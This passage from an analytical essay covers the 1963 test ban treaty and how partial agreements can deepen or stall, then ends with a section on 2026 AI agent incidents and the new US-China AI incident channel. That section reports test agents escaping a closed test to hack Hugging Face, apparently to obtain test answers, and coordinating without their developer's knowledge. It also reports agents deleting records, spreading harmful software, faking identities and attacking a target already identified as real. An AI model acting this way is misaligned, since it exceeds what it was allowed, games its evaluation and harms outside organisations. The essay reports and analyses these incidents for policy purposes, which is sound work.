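Underground tests also improved the weapons. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, credited them with making possible the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles, which each carried several warheads. He argued that the alternatives available without testing might have been "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Walske had a professional reason to praise testing, but the Congressional Research Service also concludes that underground tests soon proved very valuable. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty itself helped the superpowers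 develop their arms by making underground testing routine. That is a fair description of what happened, but atmospheric tests would have served the designers at least as well, so the treaty hastened the arms race only if it weakened the opposition to testing.

### How the public lost interest

Public support for the treaty grew quickly. Norman Cousins, the editor who had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, helped organise a citizens' campaign for ratification. By September, a Harris poll found that about four in five Americans approved.

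Public interest in nuclear weapons then collapsed. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), a study of American attitudes between 1963 and 1980, the historian Paul Boyer reported that 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959. He found that the figure had fallen to 16 per cent by 1964 and that the issue soon disappeared from the surveys. In 1963 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of catastrophe, from seven minutes to midnight back to twelve.

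Boyer gave five reasons for the change. People believed the risk had fallen, and the weapons seemed less real to them once the tests were out of sight. Hopes for peaceful atomic energy distracted them, theories of deterrence reassured them, and activists turned their attention to the Vietnam War. The first two reasons relate directly to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the worldwide movement against the bomb, credits the movement with much of the pressure that produced the treaty. He also describes how the movement then lost members because of the treaty, exhaustion and Vietnam. American groups that had campaigned against fallout, including Women Strike for Peace, began opposing the war instead.

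This is the best evidence that the treaty was a safety valve, but it does not isolate the treaty's effect. Boyer's first figure dates from four years before the treaty, during a long crisis over Berlin, so some of the fall in concern must reflect calmer relations after Cuba. The early marches of the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament had also peaked before the treaty. The decline did not last, and in June 1982 about a million people in New York demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons, although the superpowers had not tested in the air for almost twenty years. The treaty had removed a grievance that affected everyone who drank milk, and the movement found no other strong enough to replace it until relations with Moscow worsened again.

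The treaty led to the euphoria that the Joint Chiefs had feared. The safeguards protected the weapons programme from its effects, but the campaign for a comprehensive test ban had no similar protection.

### From outer space to missile defence

The first agreement to follow the 1963 treaty was to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In September 1963 Gromyko told the United Nations that the Soviet Union was ready to do this, and on 17 October, a week after the test ban took effect, the General Assembly called on all states to do the same. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this binding. The test ban probably helped, both by improving relations and by forbidding the tests in space that an orbital weapon might have needed. But neither government gave up much, because a bomb in orbit was harder to aim than a missile on the ground and offered few advantages over it.

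The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was far more important. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five that had tested by 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm. Its preamble cites the promise in the 1963 treaty to seek an end to all tests. The 1963 treaty had also accustomed more than a hundred governments to accepting a limit on nuclear activity.

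Still, other causes did more to bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland had campaigned for such a treaty since the late 1950s, China's first test in 1964 made Washington and Moscow more anxious for one, and the Americans had to abandon the allied missile fleet before the Soviets would agree. The 1963 treaty also still allowed underground tests. Kennedy's advisers knew that a new nuclear power could develop a bomb that way, and India, which had joined the treaty, did so in May 1974. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, not the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves much of the credit.

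The 1963 treaty is less closely connected to the agreements of 1972. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a treaty restricting missile defences and an agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Wan, in *Wither Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, a study of agreements meant to prevent nuclear war, attributes the talks to Soviet progress towards matching the American arsenal and to worry about new offensive and defensive weapons. Both arose from the arms race, which the 1963 treaty had allowed to continue.

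The treaty may have made missile defences easier to give up. The Joint Chiefs expected that, without atmospheric tests, both sides could build only defences "with less desirable characteristics". Neither could properly test how radar would work during high-altitude nuclear explosions. But the launcher freeze did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and underground testing, which the treaty still allowed, helped produce the warheads that weakened the freeze.

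### Thirty-three years to a comprehensive ban

The fairest way to judge the treaty is by its effect on testing, because its parties said they wanted to end all tests. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was that high because both governments wanted to keep testing. Distant seismographs could by then detect much smaller explosions and tell them from earthquakes, so the old difficulty of distinguishing the two cannot explain it.

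Even this treaty stalled in the Senate amid arguments about Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites to check their methods. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 in 1990, with stronger verification and a new version of the safeguards.

From 1977 to 1980 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain again held talks on a comprehensive test ban, and the Soviets agreed in principle to allow seismic stations on their territory. In June 1978 the directors of the two main American weapons laboratories met President Carter and argued against a ban. Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos director, later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. He may have exaggerated, since the Pentagon also objected and relations with Moscow were getting worse. But the second safeguard had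 promised to keep these laboratories strong, and fifteen years later their directors were using their influence against the treaty's stated goal.

Other governments tried to extend the ban to underground tests by amending the 1963 treaty. Any party may propose amendments, and a group led by Mexico and Indonesia secured a conference in New York in January 1991. The amendment failed because the United States and Britain opposed it and each had a veto.

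The end of the Cold War improved the prospects for a comprehensive test ban. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared a moratorium a year later. In 1992 Congress imposed one on the United States against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave other countries some leverage, because it was due to expire in 1995 unless its members extended it. When they made it permanent, they obtained a promise to finish a comprehensive test ban by the end of 1996. President Clinton signed the new treaty in September 1996 with the pen that Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2026).

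The 1963 treaty thus helped indirectly, by preserving the goal in the text of a later treaty whose members eventually insisted on it. But the delay was very long, and American and Soviet scientists carried out 1,177 tests in the meantime.

It is harder to show that a comprehensive ban would have come sooner without the partial one. Five years of negotiation and mass protest had failed to produce a comprehensive ban by 1963, and the Joint Chiefs were asking for more tests in the atmosphere. If Harriman had failed to reach an agreement, the most likely result would have been more fallout, perhaps for years. Greater public anger might then have forced a full ban once seismographs improved, but nobody can know how long that would have taken or how many people the fallout would have killed. The treaty probably weakened the pressure for a full ban, but it was still worth signing given the alternative.

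The comprehensive ban has never entered into force because 44 named countries with nuclear reactors must all ratify it first, and some have not. Clinton offered six updated safeguards, and the Joint Chiefs supported ratification with them, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat and that the United States could not be sure its warheads worked without testing them. The bargain that had won Dirksen's support in 1963 no longer won over enough Republicans, even though compliance had become much easier to check.

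Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, so nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. A 179th country had ratified by September 2026, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary. Most countries behave as if the ban were in force. Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, and the most recent test was North Korea's in September 2017.

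### Testing and arms control in 2026

That restraint is now in doubt. At the end of October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Jeffrey Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an Arms Control Wonk podcast episode, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that later administration statements left unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Within a week Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations for Russian tests. The specialists in Losey's *Experts* (2025), a Defense News article, agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up.

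In early 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a very small nuclear device at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse to resume American testing. The United States alleges that China muffled the explosion to hide it from seismographs, the method Albert Latter had proposed in 1959. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, describes the seismic data as inconclusive in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Inspectors could settle such a dispute by visiting the site, but the CTBT allows inspections only once it is in force.

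On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled nuclear tests, Reuters reported (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability*). Six days earlier, the Russian foreign ministry had said that Trump's order to prepare nuclear tests directly threatened the moratorium and that Russia would have to respond, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*Захарова*, 2026). A new underground test by either country would not break the 1963 treaty, provided the radioactive debris stayed inside that country's borders.

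Limits on the weapons themselves have lapsed. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. Jeffrey Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal six-month understanding to do nothing drastic. But Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the limits while they negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, wanted a new agreement that included China. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*), but they still had not begun by December.

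Some narrower steps remain possible. In October, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration was seeking mutual visits to US and Chinese nuclear sites, which might help with the argument over Lop Nur. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, where they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

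Trump, Xi and Putin set no timetable and announced no arms control talks when they released the Shenzhen declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals. The Arms Control Association points out that the United States, China and Russia made a stronger statement with Britain and France in 2022, naming a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. Wan records that many countries without nuclear weapons worry that talk of risk reduction can become a way to put off disarmament indefinitely.

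## When does a small agreement make a larger one more likely?

Diplomats who favour small steps expect them to lead to larger ones. Sokov, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Risk Reduction*, argue that hotlines, launch notices and similar measures have often improved the chances of arms control. Countries that see talk of risk reduction as a way to put off disarmament expect small steps to make larger ones less likely. A partial agreement is a stepping stone if it makes a deeper one more likely, and a safety valve if it makes a deeper one less likely by relieving the pressure for it. One agreement can have both effects, as the test ban of 1963 probably did.

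### How a small agreement can grow

A small arrangement can create an organisation that others later copy on a larger scale. After the Three Mile Island accident, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants and compare their performance. The Option Space says the institute became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which plant operators around the world set up after Chernobyl.

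A small agreement also gives inspectors practice. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out the 1987 missile treaty, and the agency later inspected long-range missiles under START. Shared data can settle old arguments, as American and Soviet measurements in 1988 settled one over the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests.

Supporters of small steps also hope that rivals will trust each other more once each has seen the other keep a promise. How much trust they gain depends on how hard the promise was to keep. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy and will keep any agreement it signs. If an untrustworthy rival would also keep an easy agreement nine times out of ten, seeing it comply should raise the government's confidence to only about 53 per cent. If an untrustworthy rival would keep a demanding agreement just one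 time in five, compliance should raise confidence to about 83 per cent. A hotline is much closer to the easy agreement, so keeping it should build little trust.

An agreement can also create supporters for the next one. Companies that have paid to comply want their competitors to pay too, and exporters in countries outside the agreement may press their governments to join. In a comparison of 647 environmental agreements, those restricting economic activity had more amendments and gained more new members. Arms agreements rarely get this kind of support, because weapons makers usually lose orders when governments accept limits.

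Sokov and colleagues' own account shows that small agreements can last without growing. By 2025, they write, formal talks on risk reduction among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had reached "a saturation point". Russia, and to a lesser degree China, would not discuss further technical steps until the talks dealt with what both saw as the root causes of conflict. But Russia kept using its existing arrangements with the United States.

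### How it can relieve the pressure

The 1963 treaty ended most of the fallout, and many campaigners moved on. Kennedy also had to make concessions to get it ratified. Leaders have limited influence with sceptical generals and legislators, and one who uses it on a small agreement may have too little left for a larger one.

Rivals also shift their efforts to whatever remains legal. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not of cruisers, and the naval powers began building large cruisers up to the treaty's maximum size of 10,000 tons. This gave them a reason for a broader agreement, and in London in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers as well. The limits lasted only until Japan abandoned them in 1936.

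Sometimes one side offers a weak measure to avoid a strong one. Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled companies that face both consumer boycotts and a government that might regulate them. When the government is active, companies regulate themselves to forestall public rules, which benefits them and harms the activists. Self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays public rules. Nuclear powers have a similar motive to offer small measures when other countries press them to disarm, although they may also want to reduce risk for its own sake.

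### Starting with the most willing states

States can avoid a weak agreement by leaving out those that would weaken it. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that most treaties are shallow. Two years later they proposed that a few committed states should start an agreement and admit others as they became more willing. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their model with eleven states that vote on a common limit for pollution.

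Suppose the eleven states prefer limits of 1, 2, 3, up to 11 units a year. Without a treaty, each emits its preferred amount, for a total of 66. If all eleven vote, the state in the middle decides, and the limit is 6. If only the five strictest vote, the limit is 3. The founders can then protect their limit by requiring a two-thirds majority to change it. Once the other six have joined, eight of the eleven members would vote to loosen the limit a little, but only seven would vote for 5 or more, one short of the eight needed. The table assumes that no state raises its emissions to meet the limit.

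| Arrangement | Limit | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | 66 |
| All eleven join at the start | 6 | 51 |
| Only the five strictest join | 3 | 63 |
| Five start and the other six join later | Below 5 | Below 45 |

Starting small gives the best result if the reluctant states eventually join. If they stay out, the strict treaty among five does much less good than the weak treaty among eleven. Gilligan points out that a district outvoted in a national legislature must still obey the law, but a state can refuse to sign a treaty, or sign it and cheat. The state that prefers 11 units would have to cut its emissions by more than half to join.

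Gilligan's main objection is that an agreement has to trade breadth for depth only when all its members must adopt the same policy, as countries with a single currency do. If each member can accept a different limit, one member's modest promise does not weaken anyone else's, so there is no reason to exclude that member. The trade-off should therefore matter more for a ban, which sets a limit of zero for everyone, than for a treaty that gives each state its own limit.

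In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth is present in first agreements among large groups of countries, whose interests differ more, but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a small group of states can grow into a large one over time. These results make it reasonable to start small on a problem that many countries share, but they are less useful for a dispute between two rivals, because neither can begin without the other.

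### An agreement that deepened and one that stalled

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

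The Montreal Protocol began with a partial limit. According to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency, developed countries agreed in 1987 to halve their consumption of CFCs from its 1986 level by 1998. In London in 1990 they agreed to end it completely by 2000, with developing countries following by 2010. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the dates forward. The parties amended the protocol five times between 1990 and 2016, according to *Amendments*, a list kept by the UN Environment Programme. According to The Option Space, the world has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

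The design of the protocol made it easy to tighten. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. In UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990), the parties explicitly based their new limits on these assessments. An adjustment to an existing limit binds every member without further ratification. Only a new substance requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

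Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, had developed profitable alternatives and came to support regulation.

Downs and colleagues doubt that the original Montreal Protocol was deep, because most of the early cuts in emissions came before ratification and producers were already willing to make them. If so, the protocol shows that a shallow agreement can deepen quickly. But new evidence also helped to deepen the agreement. In March 1988 a panel of scientists linked CFCs to measured ozone losses, and within weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Governments might eventually have banned CFCs without the 1987 agreement, but it probably made the ban faster and broader because they could tighten an existing text instead of negotiating a new one.

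The Mediterranean Plan began in 1975, also under the UN Environment Programme, and some scholars have praised it as an example of scientists bringing governments together. Downs and colleagues call it an embarrassing failure. The coastal states reached consensus by leaving out meaningful restrictions on dumping and any means of enforcement, and twenty years later pollution had increased. More people and industry might have increased pollution even under a better plan, so the increase is weaker evidence against the plan than it seems. The plan did lack the numerical targets for each country that made the ozone treaty easy to tighten. It also faced a harder problem, because the Mediterranean's pollution came from many towns, farms and factories, while a few large companies made most CFCs.

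A stalled agreement can recover if its members adopt a rule that is easier to check. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments began requiring separate tanks for ballast water, which reduce the need to flush oily water into the sea. Downs and colleagues report almost perfect compliance, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Inspectors could check a ship in port instead of having to catch it discharging oil at sea, and a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

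### Experiments on crowding out

Psychologists and economists have tested whether a weak policy reduces support for a strong one, an effect they call crowding out. In six experiments published in 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities asked people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge, a policy that steers people without forcing them. The nudge would have electricity companies enrol customers in renewable energy plans unless they opted out.

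In the first experiment, 201 participants imagined that they were policymakers. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when it was the only option and 55 per cent when they could also choose the nudge, although they were free to adopt both. A second experiment with 800 people found smaller drops of about eight points, which were not statistically significant on their own. In a third, with 802 people and a more painful description of the tax, support fell from 45 to 26 per cent when the green nudge was available. It stayed at 44 per cent when the nudge concerned retirement savings instead, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

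The order of the questions also affected support for the tax. In the fourth experiment, 61 per cent supported the tax if they considered it first and 43 per cent if they considered the nudge first. In the fifth, support fell similarly, from 76 to 59 per cent, among graduates of a public policy school, many of whom had worked on policy. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

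The last experiment suggested a remedy. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when people considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. It was 72 per cent when the nudge came first but the researchers also explained that it would do little to cut total emissions. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) found a similar effect among voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. However, two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announced changes to company practices could increase public support for legislation, depending on people's politics. A company's action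 may persuade some people that the problem needs a law.

These results apply only partly to treaties. Participants in the carbon tax experiments made hypothetical choices within minutes. The experiments also measured support for a policy, whereas a treaty needs a rival's consent. Even if the public had kept demanding a comprehensive test ban after 1963, either Moscow would still have had to accept inspectors or Washington would have had to do without them. Crowding out should matter most where domestic support is the main obstacle, as when a legislature must ratify a treaty.

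Telling people that a measure is small may also work less well outside an experiment, because keeping them interested for years is harder than informing them when they make a decision. Kennedy called the test ban a first step, but public interest in nuclear weapons still collapsed.

### Was a deeper agreement within reach?

In the carbon tax experiments, everyone who wanted the stronger policy could choose it, but governments often lack that choice. A partial agreement can prevent or delay a deeper one only if the deeper one was attainable. In that case, the harm from any delay has to be weighed against the good the partial agreement does in the meantime.

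A simple model makes the comparison clearer. Suppose a danger does the same expected harm every year until a full agreement ends it, and that the chance of reaching one in any given year is *p*. The average wait is then 1/*p* years. A partial agreement removes a share *s* of the yearly harm but lowers the yearly chance of a full agreement to *q*. It reduces the total expected harm if

*q* > (1 − *s*)*p*

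A partial agreement is worth having if it reduces the harm by a larger percentage than it reduces the chance of a full agreement. If *p* is 5 per cent, the average wait for a full agreement is 20 years. A partial agreement that removes 90 per cent of the harm would be worthwhile even if it stretched that wait to almost 200 years, while one that removes 10 per cent would be worthwhile only if the wait stayed under about 22 years. The model leaves out the possibility that the danger grows in the meantime, which would make delay more harmful.

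Whether the 1963 treaty passes this test therefore depends on which harm one counts. It passes easily for fallout. But it did very little to reduce the danger from growing arsenals, so even a modest delay to limits on weapons could have outweighed its benefit there.

Historians can look for signs that a deeper agreement was attainable, such as private offers that nearly met, a reliable way to check compliance, and enough votes to ratify. In 1963 the two sides were close on the number of inspections but agreed on little else. The case for a missed opportunity is stronger for the talks of 1977 to 1980, although the American weapons laboratories were by then lobbying against a ban.

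### What to check in advance

Four questions help to judge a new partial agreement before its effects are known.

- Does it set a date for review, and can members tighten it without starting again?
- Does it create a permanent body with its own staff or experts?
- Does it set a limit that others can measure?
- Does it leave a close substitute for the banned activity, and would that substitute defeat the purpose of a larger agreement?

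| Agreement | Review | Standing body | Measurable limit | Main substitute | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | None scheduled | None | Yes | Underground tests | Comprehensive ban signed after 33 years, still not in force |
| Freeze on missile launchers, 1972 | Expired after five years | Joint commission on compliance | Yes | More warheads on each missile | SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified |
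| Mediterranean Plan, 1975 | Regular meetings | UN secretariat | No | Hardly needed, as limits were so weak | Pollution still rising after 20 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | At least every four years | Secretariat and expert panels | Yes | Chemicals less harmful to ozone | Complete phase-out agreed after three years |

The fourth question seems the most important for arms control. Cooling refrigerators with a different gas helped protect the ozone layer, so the substitute served the purpose of the larger agreement. Moving nuclear tests underground let designers keep improving weapons, which supporters of a full ban wanted to stop. Review clauses and standing bodies are useful but not sufficient. Thompson, in *Rational Design in Motion*, treats flexibility as the most important feature of the climate treaties, yet global emissions are higher than when governments signed the first of them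 in 1992.

The table cannot test the checklist, because the checklist comes from the same few cases. Governments that already intend to go further are also more likely to include a review clause, so the clause may be a sign of their intentions more than a cause of what follows. The clause is still a useful sign, since governments that will not agree on a date to reconsider a limit are probably not planning to tighten it.

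## Has AI had its near-miss, and what have governments agreed?

In July and August 2026, three American AI companies and a British government agency disclosed that AI agents had attacked outside organisations during tests. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks by itself. The known damage was small, so the incidents were warning shots more than near-misses. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They have published almost nothing about how the channel will work.

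### What the agents did

All the incidents happened during tests of how well AI models could hack. Testers usually switch off some of the safeguards used in the public versions, because they want to find out the most a model can do.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had got out of a closed test and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it before OpenAI disclosed its role. The models had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, according to Paubox, an email security company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers later said the models had also used an internal message board to help each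 other without the company's knowledge.

The disclosure led Anthropic, a rival company, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three unnamed organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the test machines with internet access. In the most damaging case, a model copied user data and deleted records. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 outside computers installed. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

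In early August Meta confirmed to Fortune that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. The same week, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, reported in its *Incident Report* that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented false identities to persuade the reviewer, who rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

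### A warning or a badly built test?

Of these incidents, only OpenAI's involved models escaping from a closed test, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026). The other agents already had internet access, by accident at Anthropic and Meta and by design at AISI. Irregular said that the Meta incident did not involve a "sandbox escape", meaning an escape from a sealed test environment, or "a sophisticated cyber action" (The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026)). The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had put no limits on its agents' network access, but given that and the missing safeguards, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

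Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that the hacks were a cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way". The agents found holes in the test while pursuing tasks that people had given them. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, took the hacks as a warning. If a technology company like Hugging Face could not keep such models out, he asked, how would a rural hospital or an energy grid manage?

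In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Its instructions had told the models they had no internet access, and their written reasoning mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their written reasoning.

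Its best evidence came from replaying the Mythos 5 incident with altered details. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic cautions that a simulation may not predict real-world behaviour. Its investigators also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

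The faulty set-up explains how most of the agents reached the internet, but not why one of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7, kept attacking a company in all four runs after its reasoning had identified the target as real. In some of AISI's runs, agents also went out of bounds although they had what they needed to solve the task properly. However, Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task, and thinks that isolating the test machines would have prevented all four of its incidents. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how models may behave when precautions fail than of an immediate danger from the products people use.

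### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Brookings, an American research institute, the delegations were mismatched because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

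In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

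Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a powerful model that alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Officials from the two countries discussed an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing that May, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

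On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese side did not immediately say whether it accepted.

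Xi came to Washington that week. Late on 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI) and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next day both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

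Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their three-way summit with Putin. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a major operation or say what the human would have to do. An officer who takes seconds to approve an AI system's list of targets is involved, but may not be exercising much judgement.

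Xi publicly called for AI to remain under human control, which fits Bessent's account. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Chips stayed off the table

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

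The Americans had also kept chips out of the September talks, although Stanciuc writes that chips were the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Leaving them out made the incident channel easier to agree on, because neither government had to give up anything in the AI race. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise kept building missiles after they set up their hotline.

But the channel is still partly tied to the trade dispute. Bessent and the US trade representative negotiated it, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September AI exchanges as part of trade consultations. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, China could suspend the AI dialogue, as it suspended most military contacts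 in 2022.

### What the two governments have not said

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The theft of data from Hugging Face might not qualify. An agent's failed attempt to plant harmful code might not either, even though a failed attempt can reveal as much about a model as a successful one.

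Neither government has named the office that will send and receive the warnings. The choice matters because in 2024 Beijing treated the AI dialogue largely as a way to steady relations, while Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A diplomat whose job is to steady relations may lack the authority or technical knowledge to ask a laboratory to shut down a test at night.

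The governments have not said whether a warning is compulsory, how quickly it must come or what it must contain. Nor have they explained how they would learn of an incident in a private company. Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, identified three incidents the next day, and told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. That was quick, but the earliest of the three dated from April, and a fourth, from January, did not come to light until August. Governments could not have passed on warnings about these break-ins while the company was unaware of them.

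Under the 1988 agreement on missile launches, each side can check the other's notices against what its own satellites and radars detect. A foreign government cannot observe an AI test that goes wrong inside a company's computers unless the agent reaches a system that the government is watching. Even then, the victim may not know who is responsible. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in before it knew whose agent it was. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, a message from Washington would have been most useful in the days between those two discoveries.

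The 1963 hotline did not oblige either leader to send messages, but both used it, so an incident channel could work without rules requiring its use. However, the hotline mostly carried messages about crises that both sides could already see, while an incident channel depends on a government volunteering bad news about its own companies. India did not even warn Pakistan when one of its missiles strayed into Pakistan in 2022.

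### Did the incidents cause the agreement?

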